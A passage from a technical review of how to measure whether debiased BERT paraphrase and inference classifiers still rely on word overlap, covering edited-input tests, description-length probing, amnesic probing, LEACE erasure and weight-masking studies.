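| 0.8 to 1 | 92.9 | 83.0 |
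| 0.6 to 0.8 | 85.2 | 86.2 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 74.2 | 91.9 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 64.5 | 95.1 |
| Above 0, below 0.2 | 55.5 | 96.7 |
| None | 61.6 | 95.2 |

For non-entailments, accuracy is low almost only at full overlap. For entailments, accuracy falls steadily as overlap falls, a pattern Rajaee and colleagues call the reverse bias. Longer training, forgettable examples and product of experts all improved accuracy on non-entailments with full overlap, but none helped with low-overlap entailments.

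This may be compatible with the reduction in Δp, which came from lowering the overlap of entailments. Δp is the difference between two probabilities, so it also shrinks if the model becomes less sure of the original pair. In Rajaee and colleagues' experiments, product of experts lowered BERT's accuracy on HANS entailments from 98.5% to 71.6%. Ravuru and Srivastava report only the percentage reduction in Δp, so it is unclear which of the two probabilities changed.

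Paraphrase classifiers probably also have the reverse bias, a tendency to reject low-overlap pairs. *SMoA* (2023) describes this bias and trains against it with the rewritten pairs that Nighojkar and Licato collected. However, its test sets are the two parts of PAWS and a set for biased words, none of which targets that error.

### The measure applied to a paraphrase pair

Take two questions that are paraphrases:

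- How do I lose weight quickly?
- How can I lose weight quickly?

The two questions share five of their six words, an overlap of 0.83. Changing the second question to "How can I slim down fast?" keeps its meaning and number of words, but the questions then share only "how" and "I", so the overlap falls to 0.33.

In an invented example, an ordinary classifier gives the original pair a paraphrase probability of 0.96 and the edited pair 0.66, a drop of 0.30. After debiasing, the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.76, a drop of 0.14. The drop has more than halved, and the classifier is also better at recognizing the low-overlap paraphrase. If the debiased probabilities had been 0.80 and 0.66, the drop would still be 0.14, but the classifier would be no better at recognizing that paraphrase. A study should therefore report both probabilities as well as the difference.

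The same measurement is also needed on non-paraphrases, such as the good-and-bad-person pair. For these, a high paraphrase probability on the original pair is an error, and successful debiasing should lower it. If paraphrase resembles inference, most of the effect will appear as soon as the overlap drops below 1, so the size of the edit matters less than it does for paraphrases.

### Fluency, length and rare words

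This edit changes word frequency as well as overlap, since "slim down" is less common than "lose weight". A language model that rewrites the sentence may also lengthen it or correct spelling mistakes.

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) measured how much such side effects matter for reward models, which score a language model's answers. In one test, they examined whether a film review's score depends on its starting with a vowel. The true effect should be about zero. They added spelling mistakes to the reviews that started with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite each one so that it no longer did. GPT-4o also corrected the spelling. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, so a simple comparison would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points.

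Their solution is to have GPT-4o rewrite the review to start with a consonant, then rewrite the result to start with a vowel again. They compare only the two rewritten versions. Both had correct spelling and scored −5.6, for an effect of zero. Over the whole test, the effect estimated from the double rewrite stayed near zero however many mistakes they added, while the estimate from the single rewrite became more and more misleading.

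The method assumes that side effects do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. This is doubtful for overlap, because lowering it requires new and often rarer words, while raising it again brings back the common ones. A design with four versions of each pair avoids the problem by using each wording equally often at high and low overlap. The probabilities are again invented:

| First question | Second question | Overlap | Before debiasing | After debiasing |
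|---|---|---|---|---|
| lose weight quickly | lose weight quickly | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| slim down fast | slim down fast | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| lose weight quickly | slim down fast | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| slim down fast | lose weight quickly | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.74 |

The estimate is the average of the two high-overlap rows minus the average of the two low-overlap rows. It is 0.90 − 0.64 = 0.26 before debiasing and 0.86 − 0.75 = 0.11 after. The single edit gave higher values, 0.30 and 0.14, so in this example part of its drop came from the unfamiliar wording.

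This design cannot separate reliance on overlap from failure to learn a synonym, because a classifier that has never learned that "slim down" means "lose weight" will also give the mixed pairs a lower probability. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues found that BERT failed 22.8% of simple synonym tests, such as "How can I become more vocal?" and "How can I become more outspoken?", and RoBERTa failed 39.2%. Using only synonyms that the classifier handles correctly in such short questions would reduce this problem.

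### Edits that change the meaning

If an edit changes the meaning relation, the prediction should change, and the measure wrongly counts that change as reliance. In a human check of 50 accepted UNMASK edits for inference, 45 kept the correct label and the other five were borderline, such as a change from "never" to "rarely". If 10% of the overlap edits turned entailments into neutral pairs, and BERT correctly lowered its probability by 80 points on each, those edits alone would contribute −8 points to the average Δp, more than half of the −11 to −15 points measured for overlap.

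Another reason UNMASK's figures are upper limits is that when a pair has several of the listed features, GPT-4o tries to remove them all at once, so each feature's Δp can include the effects of the others. The three overlap features are nearly identical, so their effects cannot be added together.

Human checking does not fully settle whether an edit changed the meaning. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) measures the same kind of probability shift after language models reword claims. Its annotators agreed that changes in meaning were uncommon but disagreed about which claims had changed. A study of paraphrase pairs could have several people label every edited pair and report the shift separately for the pairs on which they all agree. If the shift were much smaller for those pairs, changes in meaning would be the likely cause of the difference.

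## Reading the shortcut from the model's internal representation

Edited inputs show how a prediction responds when the shortcut changes, while probing tests whether the classifier's internal vectors contain information about the shortcut. If debiasing worked by removing information about overlap from those vectors, overlap should be harder to recover with a probe afterwards. Mendelson and Belinkov found that debiasing natural language inference models usually made overlap easier to recover.

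### Why a probe's accuracy can mislead

To probe a fine-tuned BERT for overlap, a researcher freezes its weights, runs sentence pairs through it and saves the CLS vector of each pair. The researcher then labels each pair as high overlap or not and trains a classifier, called a probe, to predict that label from the vector alone. Mendelson and Belinkov used linear probes, which can only compare a weighted sum of the vector's numbers with a threshold.

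A probe's high accuracy may come from memorization rather than from information that is easy to extract from the vectors. Voita and Titov (2020) show this in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* using ELMo, an older language model. They trained a probe to predict each word's part of speech from ELMo's vectors. In a control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag, so the probe could only memorize. On ELMo's lowest layer, the probe scored 93.7% on the real task and 96.3% on the control. On the next layer, it scored 97.5% on the real task and 91.9% on the control, a gap of only 5.6 points.

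Accuracy also measures only the probe's final performance, not how many examples the probe needed to reach that level. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) adds that the results of ordinary probes depend heavily on how the researcher sets them up.

### Counting the bits

Minimum description length replaces accuracy with a number of bits. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the vectors, but only Alice has the marks, and Alice wants to send them to Bob as briefly as possible. If a probe gives the correct mark a probability of p, an ideal code needs −log₂ p bits for it. That is 1 bit at p = 0.5, 0.51 bits at 0.7 and 0.07 bits at 0.95. Bob doesn't have a trained probe, so in online coding the two of them build one as they go:

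1. Alice sends a first small block of marks without a probe, at 1 bit each.
2. Alice and Bob each train the same probe, from the same random seed, on the marks sent so far.
3. Alice uses that probe to encode the next block.
4. They retrain on everything sent and repeat until no marks are left.

The total length is

L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σ_i log₂ p_i(marks t_i + 1 to t_{i+1} | their vectors)

where K is the number of possible marks, t_i is how many Alice has sent after block i, and p_i is the probe trained on those. A probe that learns from few examples makes the later blocks cheap. Compression compares this total with the cost of sending all n marks without a probe:

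compression = n log₂ K / L_online

For 1,000 pairs, half of them with high overlap, the uniform code takes 1,000 bits. A compression of 3.2 means the online code takes about 312 bits, and a compression of 4.9 means about 204.

Code length separates the two ELMo tasks far better than accuracy does. On one layer, accuracy was 97.5% for the part-of-speech tags and 91.9% for the random tags, while the code lengths were 96,000 and 515,000 bits. Voita and Titov also found that code length, unlike accuracy, stayed stable across ten probe settings.

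### Mendelson and Belinkov's results

Mendelson and Belinkov fine-tuned BERT-base on two inference datasets, SNLI and MNLI, and on FEVER, where the model judges whether evidence supports a claim. They then probed the CLS vector for three properties:

- Overlap: every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise.
- Subsequence: the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise.
- Negation: the hypothesis or claim contains at least one of 27 negative words, such as "not" or "nobody".

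They tested overlap and subsequence on the inference datasets and negation on all three. In every probing set, half the pairs had the property. For MNLI this left 18,542 training pairs for overlap, 5,432 for subsequence and 126,232 for negation.

The debiased models used debiased focal loss, product of experts or confidence regularization. The bias-only model used hand-made features, a small training subset or TinyBERT. In some versions the bias-only and main models trained together instead of one after the other. The table gives the MNLI results, averaged over five seeds. The HANS columns show accuracy only on conflicting pairs, which have the property but are not entailments.

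| Training | Bias-only model | Overlap compression | Overlap probe accuracy | HANS, overlap | Subsequence compression | HANS, subsequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | – | 1.4 | 59.7 | – | 1.4 | – |
| Pretrained only | – | 1.9 | 77.4 | – | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | – | 3.2 | 88.8 | 38.9 | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| Focal loss, together | features | 4.0 | 92.6 | 67.4 | 4.4 | 28.4 |
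| Product of experts, together | features | 4.0 | 91.7 | 65.3 | 4.2 | 17.4 |
| Confidence regularization | subset | 4.6 | 92.3 | 53.2 | 4.3 | 18.4 |
| Focal loss | subset | 4.1 | 92.2 | 57.1 | 3.9 | 38.4 |
| Focal loss | TinyBERT | 4.8 | 93.6 | 75.3 | 4.6 | 45.9 |
| Focal loss, together | TinyBERT | 4.9 | 93.0 | 74.0 | 4.7 | 57.6 |
| Product of experts | TinyBERT | 3.6 | 90.9 | 63.5 | 3.9 | 13.2 |
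| Product of experts, together | TinyBERT | 4.2 | 92.0 | 73.1 | 4.3 | 27.2 |

All eight debiased models made fewer errors on conflicting pairs than ordinary BERT, and both properties were easier to recover from them. Overlap compression rose from 3.2 to between 3.6 and 4.9, while accuracy on the conflicting overlap pairs rose from 38.9% to as much as 75.3%. The HANS figure for ordinary BERT has a standard deviation of 18.8 points across seeds, but the compression figures vary much less (0.1 to 0.5).

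Ordinary fine-tuning had already raised overlap compression from 1.9 to 3.2. This fits what Rajaee and colleagues found: overlap did not bias pretrained BERT towards either label, but a few training examples were enough to bias it towards "entailment".

The random network's compression of 1.4 is oddly high. A probe that learns nothing should have a compression of 1, and this one was right only 60% of the time. Random networks scored between 1.37 and 1.48 on almost all the two-way probes in the paper. The uniform length was probably calculated in bits and the online length in natural-log units, which would multiply every compression by 1/ln 2, or 1.44. The true values for 3.2 and 4.9 would then be about 2.2 and 3.4, or 451 and 294 bits per 1,000 pairs. The comparison between models would not change, since the factor is the same for all of them.

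Mendelson and Belinkov also varied the strength of debiasing within one method. They trained MNLI models with focal loss, using TinyBERT as the bias-only model, and raised the exponent γ from 1 to 4. Compression for both overlap and subsequence rose as γ increased. This is cleaner evidence than the comparison between methods, where the loss, the bias-only model and the training schedule can all differ.

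### Exceptions and weak correlations

For each probe, the paper reports the correlation, across the debiased models, between compression and the gain in accuracy on a challenge set. The challenge set is HANS for overlap and subsequence, and for negation it is either a "hard" subset of SNLI or MNLI or a version of FEVER that a model cannot solve from the claim alone.

| Probe | Dataset | Ordinary BERT | Debiased models | Debiased models above ordinary BERT | Correlation |
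|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | MNLI | 3.2 | 3.6–4.9 | 8 of 8 | 0.36 |
| Overlap | SNLI | 4.6 | 4.1–5.8 | 5 of 7 | 0.75 |
| Subsequence | MNLI | 3.2 | 3.9–4.7 | 8 of 8 | 0.63 |
| Subsequence | SNLI | 5.4 | 4.4–6.7 | 5 of 7 | 0.67 |
| Negation | MNLI | 2.42 | 2.60–2.85 | 7 of 7 | −0.26 |
| Negation | SNLI | 3.48 | 4.41–5.24 | 6 of 6 | 0.76 |
| Negation | FEVER | 2.97 | 3.00–3.31 | 7 of 7 | 0.29 |

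Compression was higher than the ordinary model's in 46 of 50 comparisons, though some of the differences are tiny, especially on FEVER. The correlations are much weaker evidence. To be significant at the 5% level, a correlation must exceed about 0.71 with eight models, 0.75 with seven, and 0.81 with six. None of the seven correlations does, although the one for overlap on SNLI comes very close. The models are also not independent, because several share a bias-only model. The results therefore support the claim that debiasing tends to raise compression, but not the stronger claim that the most successful debiasing raises it most.

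The correlation for negation on MNLI was negative because some models gained compression without gaining accuracy. Confidence regularization had the highest compression, 2.85, but scored 76.6% on the hard subset, compared with 76.7% for ordinary BERT.

The SNLI exceptions matter more because they show that a model can improve on conflicting pairs without encoding overlap more strongly. Confidence regularization and one focal-loss model had lower overlap compression than ordinary BERT (4.2 and 4.1, against 4.6) but higher accuracy on conflicting HANS pairs (62.0% and 55.7%, against 48.4%).

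The probe may also be detecting a feature that correlates with overlap rather than overlap itself. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) reports that probes gave some weight to other features even in a setup designed to favor the target concept. In MNLI, the label is the obvious candidate because full-overlap pairs are usually entailments. Mendelson and Belinkov repeated the analysis separately for each label and found the same trends, which makes this explanation less likely.

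### Why overlap might become easier to read

A model may have to represent overlap to discount it. The training losses make this plausible. In the earlier example of confidence regularization, the target probability was 0.93 for a pair that conflicted with the shortcut and 0.57 for a pair that fit it. A model can match both targets only if its final vector distinguishes the two pairs. Product of experts has a similar effect, since it pushes the main model towards equal probabilities for the two labels on pairs where the bias-only model already predicts the correct label.

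For focal loss, the arithmetic suggests something stronger. Suppose that the shortcut gives the right label for 90% of high-overlap pairs, that there are two labels, and that the bias-only model gives the shortcut's label a probability of 0.9. The consistent pairs then have a total weight of 0.9 × 0.1^γ and the conflicting pairs 0.1 × 0.9^γ, so

consistent weight / conflicting weight = 9^(1 − γ)

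At γ = 0, the consistent pairs outweigh the conflicting ones nine to one. At γ = 1, the two groups balance, and overlap no longer predicts the label. At γ = 2, the value Mendelson and Belinkov used for most of their focal-loss models, the conflicting pairs outweigh the consistent ones nine to one, so high overlap becomes strong evidence against the shortcut's label. At γ = 4, the ratio is 729 to one. A model trained with γ above 1 therefore benefits from encoding overlap, and benefits more as γ rises. Its accuracy on conflicting HANS pairs would improve even if it had only reversed the shortcut. The example is idealized, because a real bias-only model is less well calibrated, but it shows that higher compression could come from discounting overlap or from relying on it in the opposite direction.

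Debiasing might instead make training harder and sharpen many features, including overlap. Mendelson and Belinkov tested this by running nine standard linguistic probes on their MNLI models, for properties such as the tense of the main verb and whether the subject is singular or plural. On average, compression rose after debiasing for all nine properties, but for eight of them it rose by only 1% to 7%, compared with 34% for overlap. Compression for the ninth, sentence length, rose by half, but the figure for ordinary BERT varied so much between seeds (1.49 ± 1.2) that this rise is weak evidence.

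General sharpening therefore seems to explain only a small part of the increase. However, these probes test for properties of a single sentence, while overlap is a relation between two, so debiasing might still sharpen everything that involves comparing sentences, including comparisons the task needs. One of the nine probes detects whether two neighboring words have been swapped. Its average accuracy on the debiased models was 51.6%, barely above chance, so there is no sign that they had become sensitive to word order in general.

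The remaining reading is that, if the shortcut is still in the vectors, a later change to the classifier could bring it back into use. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022) raises this concern about gender bias, since someone might reuse a superficially debiased model for another task. This reading is compatible with the other two and easy to test. A researcher could freeze a debiased model, retrain only its classification layer on the original data, and see whether accuracy on conflicting pairs falls back.

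Higher compression does not count as evidence of more reliance under any of the three readings, and other experiments support that caution. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) trained models on tasks that either did or did not require a property, such as the tense of a verb or the number of its subject. Probes detected the property about equally well in both cases, so a model can encode a property that does not help with its task.

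### Later results on inference

Two later studies repeated the overlap probe on MNLI models and found the same increase for the older debiasing methods. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding*, compared three of those methods with a contrastive method of their own. It pulls together the vectors of pairs that share a label but differ in their bias features, and pushes apart those with similar bias features and different labels. Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, tested ten methods, including their own, InterpoLL. For a training pair that fits the shortcut, InterpoLL mixes in the vector of a conflicting pair with the same label:

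z = (1 − λ) z_consistent + λ z_conflicting, with λ drawn at random between 0 and 0.5

HANS accuracy in this table covers all pairs, consistent and conflicting.

| Method | Compression, Lyu and colleagues | HANS | Compression, Korakakis and colleagues | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 3.29 | 61.2 | 2.9 | 62.4 |
| Reweighting | 3.68 | 66.2 | – | – |
| Product of experts | 3.68 | 67.3 | 3.9 | 69.7 |
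| Confidence regularization | 4.34 | 64.9 | 4.5 | 71.9 |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | – | – | 3.0 | 72.3 |
| GroupDRO | – | – | 3.1 | 72.5 |
| Contrastive method | 2.79 | 68.3 | – | – |
| InterpoLL | – | – | 2.7 | 75.6 |

In both studies, the method with the best HANS score also had the lowest compression, so successful debiasing need not make overlap easier to read from the model's representation. Across the ten methods in Korakakis and colleagues' study, the correlation between compression and HANS accuracy is about −0.5, which is opposite in sign to Mendelson and Belinkov's correlation and no more significant.

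Both new methods act directly on the vectors, so they partly train for lower compression. The drop is clear for the contrastive method, which also lowered overlap compression on SNLI from 4.39 to 3.14. InterpoLL's drop from 2.9 to 2.7 is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.3, so InterpoLL may only have avoided an increase. In the 2025 figures, product of experts and Just Train Twice have identical probe results in every column, including the standard deviations, so one row is probably a copying error.

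Deep Feature Reweighting gives the plainest example of the gap between what a model encodes and what it uses. It retrains only the classification layer, so the information in the CLS vector should stay the same. Compression barely changed, from 2.9 to 3.0, but HANS accuracy rose by ten points. Ravuru and Srivastava, however, found that retraining that layer alone did not improve robustness, so the size of the gain evidently depends on the setup.

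Research on gender bias suggests the opposite. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* found that models with lower gender compression tended to score better on measures of biased behavior, and recommends compression as an indicator of bias. *BLIND* (2022) also reports results that disagree with Mendelson and Belinkov's, and suggests that the difference may arise because their methods model the biased features explicitly. *MultiContrievers* (2024) goes further and describes the ease of extracting a feature as predictive of shortcut use.

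Much of the conflict may arise because some features are more useful to their task than others. A system that identifies a person's occupation from a biography has little legitimate use for gender, so less gender information is usually a good sign. A paraphrase classifier, however, needs to know which words match, so low compression for overlap could mean that it relies less on the shortcut or that it compares the two sentences poorly.

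### The missing paraphrase experiment

No published study appears to have run an overlap probe on QQP classifiers before and after debiasing. Korakakis and colleagues trained on QQP, where InterpoLL raised PAWS accuracy from 33.8% to 56.9%, but they ran their probes only on MNLI.

The closest work on QQP, *CausalAPM* (Gao, Dou and colleagues, 2023), builds an overlap predictor into the model. It compresses BERT's output to 64 numbers and trains four of them to predict the share of words that the two questions have in common. It also trains the encoder to stop a second network from predicting those four numbers from the other 60. The final prediction draws mainly on the 60 and gives the four a small weight. On PAWS, accuracy rose from 9.8% to 31.3% on non-paraphrases but fell from 96.9% to 79.1% on paraphrases, so the mean of the two rose by only about two points. Training a new probe on the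 60 numbers would test whether they still contain overlap information, since another predictor may succeed even if the one used in training failed.

*Kernel-Whitening* (Gao, Dou and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier method from the same group that reduces the covariance between features of the sentence vector. This covariance doesn't measure overlap information either, because a linear transformation that keeps every dimension can remove all of it without changing what a linear probe can recover.

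An experiment that filled the gap could follow Mendelson and Belinkov's design, with some changes for paraphrase:

1. **Models.** Fine-tune BERT-base on QQP with at least five seeds per method. Include ordinary training, ordinary training for as many steps as the slowest debiasing method, product of experts, confidence regularization, and focal loss at several values of γ. Add a model trained on QQP plus PAWS pairs, since that is the one known to have learned to tell reordered questions apart. Random and pretrained networks give the lower limits.
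2. **Properties.** Probe for full overlap, where every word of the shorter question occurs in the longer one, and separately for overlap above or below the median. The two errors that Rajaee and colleagues found in inference models occur at different levels of overlap, so a single cutoff could miss one of them.
3. **Labels.** Within paraphrases and within non-paraphrases, use equal numbers of pairs with and without the property. Without this balance, a vector that contained only the label would let a probe identify QQP pairs with identical bags of words with more than 70% accuracy, because most of them are paraphrases.
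4. **Controls.** Run the same probe on random marks, to measure memorization. Run it also on relations between the questions that are not the target shortcut, such as whether they have the same number of words and whether their shared words come in the same order. If compression rose equally for all of these, debiasing would have sharpened sentence comparison in general.

The high- and low-overlap pairs should also come from the same source. QQP has few high-overlap non-paraphrases, but if these pairs came from PAWS instead, the probe might detect the artificial style of swapped sentences. *CogBias* (2026) describes a similar mistake in a study of language models. Its probes were almost perfect at every layer, including early ones that do little semantic processing, and it concludes that they had detected an instruction present in only one of the two sets of prompts. It proposes keeping such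 text the same in both sets and varying only the content of interest.

In Mendelson and Belinkov's MNLI results, overlap compression typically had a standard deviation of about 0.3. With five seeds per method, a difference of roughly 0.4 between two averages would be distinguishable from noise, and most of the increases they found were larger than that.

The experiment would be most useful if it also estimated R on the same models, with edited pairs at high and low overlap. If compression rose and R was close to zero, the classifier would have learned to detect overlap and discount it. If R became negative, the classifier would have reversed the shortcut, as the focal-loss arithmetic predicts for large γ. If R stayed high, debiasing would have failed, regardless of any change in compression.

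## Intervening on the network's internal parts

To test whether a prediction uses the information that a probe finds, a researcher can remove or replace an internal part of the network, such as a direction in a vector, an attention head or a set of weights, and keep the input the same. The basic measure is the change in output:

effect = p(paraphrase | original network) − p(paraphrase | altered network)

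Conflicting pairs are the most informative. Suppose, using invented figures, that a classifier gives the good-and-bad-person pair a paraphrase probability of 0.9, and removing one part of the network lowers it to 0.4. That part was pushing the prediction towards the wrong answer. If debiasing stopped the decision from depending on overlap, removing the corresponding part of the debiased classifier should barely change the probability.

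Intervening on the network's internal parts leaves the wording unchanged, so it avoids the rare words and changes of tone that can distort results when inputs are edited. But the altered network may produce vectors that no real sentence pair would, and it can fail for that reason alone.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested which grammatical properties BERT-base uses when it predicts words. Their method removes a property from BERT's final vectors in four steps:

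1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the vectors.
2. Project the vectors so that the directions this classifier used disappear.
3. Repeat with new classifiers until the best one scores within a point of always guessing the most common value.
4. Pass the altered vectors to BERT's word-prediction layer and measure the change in its accuracy and its probabilities.

Removing anything from a vector can do damage, so the control was to remove the same number of random directions. A property counts as used only if removing it does more damage than the control. BERT's word accuracy was about 94% before any removal.

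| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common value | Directions removed | Word accuracy, property removed | Word accuracy, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
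| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe could recover phrase boundaries well, but removing this information did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had no significant correlation with the effect of removal. The comparison with random deletion matters most for grammatical relations. Removing information about them cut word accuracy by 87 points, but the procedure deleted 738 of the vector's 768 dimensions, and deleting as many at random cut it by 82.

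Another control checks whether the procedure removed other information besides the property. Elazar and colleagues gave the model the property's correct value as an extra input and retrained the word-prediction layer. Accuracy recovered to at least 92% for every property except grammatical relations. It reached only 74% there, so removing grammatical relations had also removed other information.

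A property that has no effect in the last layer may still have had one in an earlier layer. Elazar and colleagues suggest this for phrase boundaries, which BERT may process in earlier layers. Likewise, erasing overlap only from a paraphrase classifier's final CLS vector could miss an effect that overlap had earlier in the network.

### What LEACE removes

Removing directions one classifier at a time deletes more than necessary. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess at a property exactly when the average vector is the same for every value of the property. For overlap, high-overlap and low-overlap pairs would need the same average vector. LEACE achieves this with the smallest possible change to the vectors, measured by mean squared distance:

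r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

Here μ is the average vector, W rescales the data so that it varies equally in all directions, P picks out the part that correlates with the property, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. The formula subtracts that part from x. For a yes-or-no property, LEACE removes at most one direction, whereas amnesic probing removed 22 and 36 directions for the two phrase boundaries. Because the network may use the property in earlier layers, Belrose and colleagues also apply LEACE at every layer in turn, which they call concept scrubbing.

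The guarantee covers only linear classifiers and the data used to fit the formula. That suits the last step of a paraphrase classifier, which computes its scores from the CLS vector with a linear layer. Earlier layers are not linear and could still use whatever information remains.

### Why erasing overlap damages the task

The main weakness of erasure is that it can destroy information the task needs. In Ravuru and Srivastava's sentiment test, erasing eight features with LEACE cut BERT's accuracy from 92.07% to 72.22%. On MNLI, erasing the features that had passed their edit test, including three overlap features, lowered BERT's accuracy by about 15 points. The number of directions removed probably doesn't explain these drops, since removing 22 random directions lowered the accuracy of Elazar and colleagues' BERT by only 0.1 points.

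He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, explain why this happens whenever the property correlates with the label. Suppose 60% of high-overlap pairs and 20% of low-overlap pairs are paraphrases (invented figures). Let m₁ be a linear classifier's average score for paraphrases and m₀ its average score for non-paraphrases, and suppose that overlap makes no difference among pairs with the same label. The averages for the two overlap groups are then

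high overlap: 0.6 m₁ + 0.4 m₀

low overlap: 0.2 m₁ + 0.8 m₀

Suppose the share of paraphrases is 40 percentage points higher among sentence pairs with high word overlap than among those with low overlap. Let m₁ and m₀ be a linear classifier's mean scores for paraphrases and non-paraphrases. If the score doesn't depend on overlap among pairs with the same label, the mean scores of the high- and low-overlap groups differ by 0.4(m₁ − m₀). LEACE, which removes linear information about overlap from the classifier's input representation, forces this difference to zero. Then either m₁ equals m₀, and the score no longer separates paraphrases from non-paraphrases on average, or the score must depend on overlap among pairs with the same label.

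If paraphrases score 5 points of log-odds above non-paraphrases at the same overlap, high-overlap pairs must score 2 points below low-overlap pairs with the same label for the two overlap groups to have the same average score. High overlap would then count against a paraphrase, and R, the measure of reliance, would probably be negative. Ordinary LEACE therefore does not produce a classifier with R = 0, even when the erasure works perfectly.

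He and colleagues propose a variant of LEACE that equalizes the averages separately within each label. This is closer to the definition of R, which also holds the meaning relation fixed. In their tests on images, the erased attribute was still readable among images with the same label after ordinary LEACE in all four general-purpose models. On chest X-rays, where the label was a collapsed lung and the attribute was a chest tube, the variant recovered most of the accuracy that linear classifiers had lost under LEACE.

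For a paraphrase classifier, the variant would face the same shortage of high-overlap non-paraphrases in QQP as an overlap probe does.

### Reading an ablation gap

The same correlation between property and label affects the simplest erasure measure, which removes one direction and compares the loss of accuracy across groups. Deng, Lin and Yang (2026), in *BiasFlow*, used it on image classifiers, for example to test whether a hair-color classifier depends on the person's sex. They take the direction w that joins the average vectors of images with and without the attribute, scaled to length 1, and remove it from each image's vector z:

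z̃ = z − (z · w) w

They then compute how much accuracy drops for images with the attribute and for images without it. The ablation gap is the absolute difference between the two drops.

Deng and colleagues warn against interpreting this gap as reliance, partly because w can contain label information. In the invented paraphrase example, the average vectors of high- and low-overlap pairs would differ by 0.4 times the difference between the average vectors of paraphrases and non-paraphrases, even if overlap had no other effect on them. Removing w would then remove some of the classifier's label information.

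The absolute value also hides the direction of the effect. Suppose removing w lowers accuracy by 10 points on consistent pairs and raises it by 10 on conflicting pairs, as one would expect if the classifier relied on overlap. The gap is 20 points. It would also be 20 if accuracy rose on consistent pairs and fell on conflicting ones, which would suggest that the classifier treated high overlap as evidence against a paraphrase. A study should therefore report the signed change for each group.

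Comparisons before and after debiasing are also harder to interpret because w comes from each model's own vectors. A smaller gap could mean that the classifier uses the direction less, or that w now points in a different direction. Fitting the same kind of direction within each label for both models would remove part of this problem.

*BiasFlow* also tests debiased image models without removing anything from them. Deng and colleagues froze the models and trained a new classification layer on the original biased data. For GroupDRO, which trains a model to do well on its worst group, accuracy on that group was 86.3% with the original layer and 40.7% with the new one. An ordinary model with a new layer scored 40.0%. The shortcut was therefore still available inside the debiased model, but the test does not show that GroupDRO's original layer used it. The higher compression that Mendelson and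 Belinkov found after debiasing may also mean that shortcuts remained available.

### Removing weights from a QQP classifier

In the closest intervention study for paraphrase, *Debiasing Masks*, Meissner, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) removed individual weights. They fine-tuned BERT-base on QQP, froze its weights, and learned a mask that sets some of them to zero. To learn the mask, they trained a score for each weight for 12 epochs, and the mask removes any weight whose score falls below a threshold. They trained the scores with debiased focal loss, using a two-layer BERT as the bias-only model.

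For comparison, they retrained BERT with the same debiasing method and no mask. They also trained a mask with the ordinary loss and the same pruning settings, which shows what removing weights does without debiasing. The table gives averages over five seeds. The last two columns are calculated on the assumption that the test pairs were the 677 PAWS-QQP development pairs, of which 28.2% are paraphrases.

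| Model | QQP | PAWS | PAWS non-paraphrases | PAWS paraphrases | Mean of the two labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 92.07 | 44.28 | 23.37 | *97.5* | *60.4* |
| Mask, ordinary loss | 90.91 | 37.61 | 16.38 | *91.6* | *54.0* |
| Retrained with debiasing | 88.79 | 43.50 | 27.16 | *85.1* | *56.1* |
| Mask, debiasing loss | 89.61 | 44.34 | 28.56 | *84.5* | *56.5* |

Wang and colleagues' comparison of debiasing methods lists the debiasing mask's scores of 89.6 and 44.3 as F1, but they are probably accuracies. The 92.07 for ordinary BERT is close to its usual QQP accuracy, while its F1 is about 88. If the mask's scores are accuracies, its apparent gain of 0.3 F1 points on PAWS came from comparing two different measures.

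BERT's accuracy on PAWS non-paraphrases was 5.2 percentage points higher with the debiasing mask than without it, but its overall accuracy on PAWS hardly changed. Since most PAWS pairs are non-paraphrases, accuracy on paraphrases must have fallen by more than 5.2 points. The estimated drop is 13 points, and the average of the two accuracies fell by about four. The mask made BERT answer "paraphrase" less often on these pairs without making it better at distinguishing paraphrases from non-paraphrases.

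The debiasing mask looks better when compared with the mask trained with the ordinary loss. It was 12 points more accurate on non-paraphrases, and its mean accuracy was 2.5 points higher. So the debiasing loss changed which weights the search removed, but removing weights in this way was harmful even with the ordinary loss. The two masks are also not exactly matched in size, because the same threshold and settings can remove different numbers of weights under different losses.

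For one of their masks, Meissner and colleagues report the share of weights removed from each part of the network, but not the overall share. The search removed more weights from early layers than from late ones, and more from attention than from the other linear layers. Meissner and colleagues suggest that attention heads may play an important role in encoding the shortcut.

The pattern is weak evidence of where the shortcut is stored. As they point out, late layers are specific to the task, so the search may remove early weights because removing them hurts performance less. Comparing the pattern with the one in the mask trained on the ordinary loss would help, since removing late weights hurts performance in both searches.

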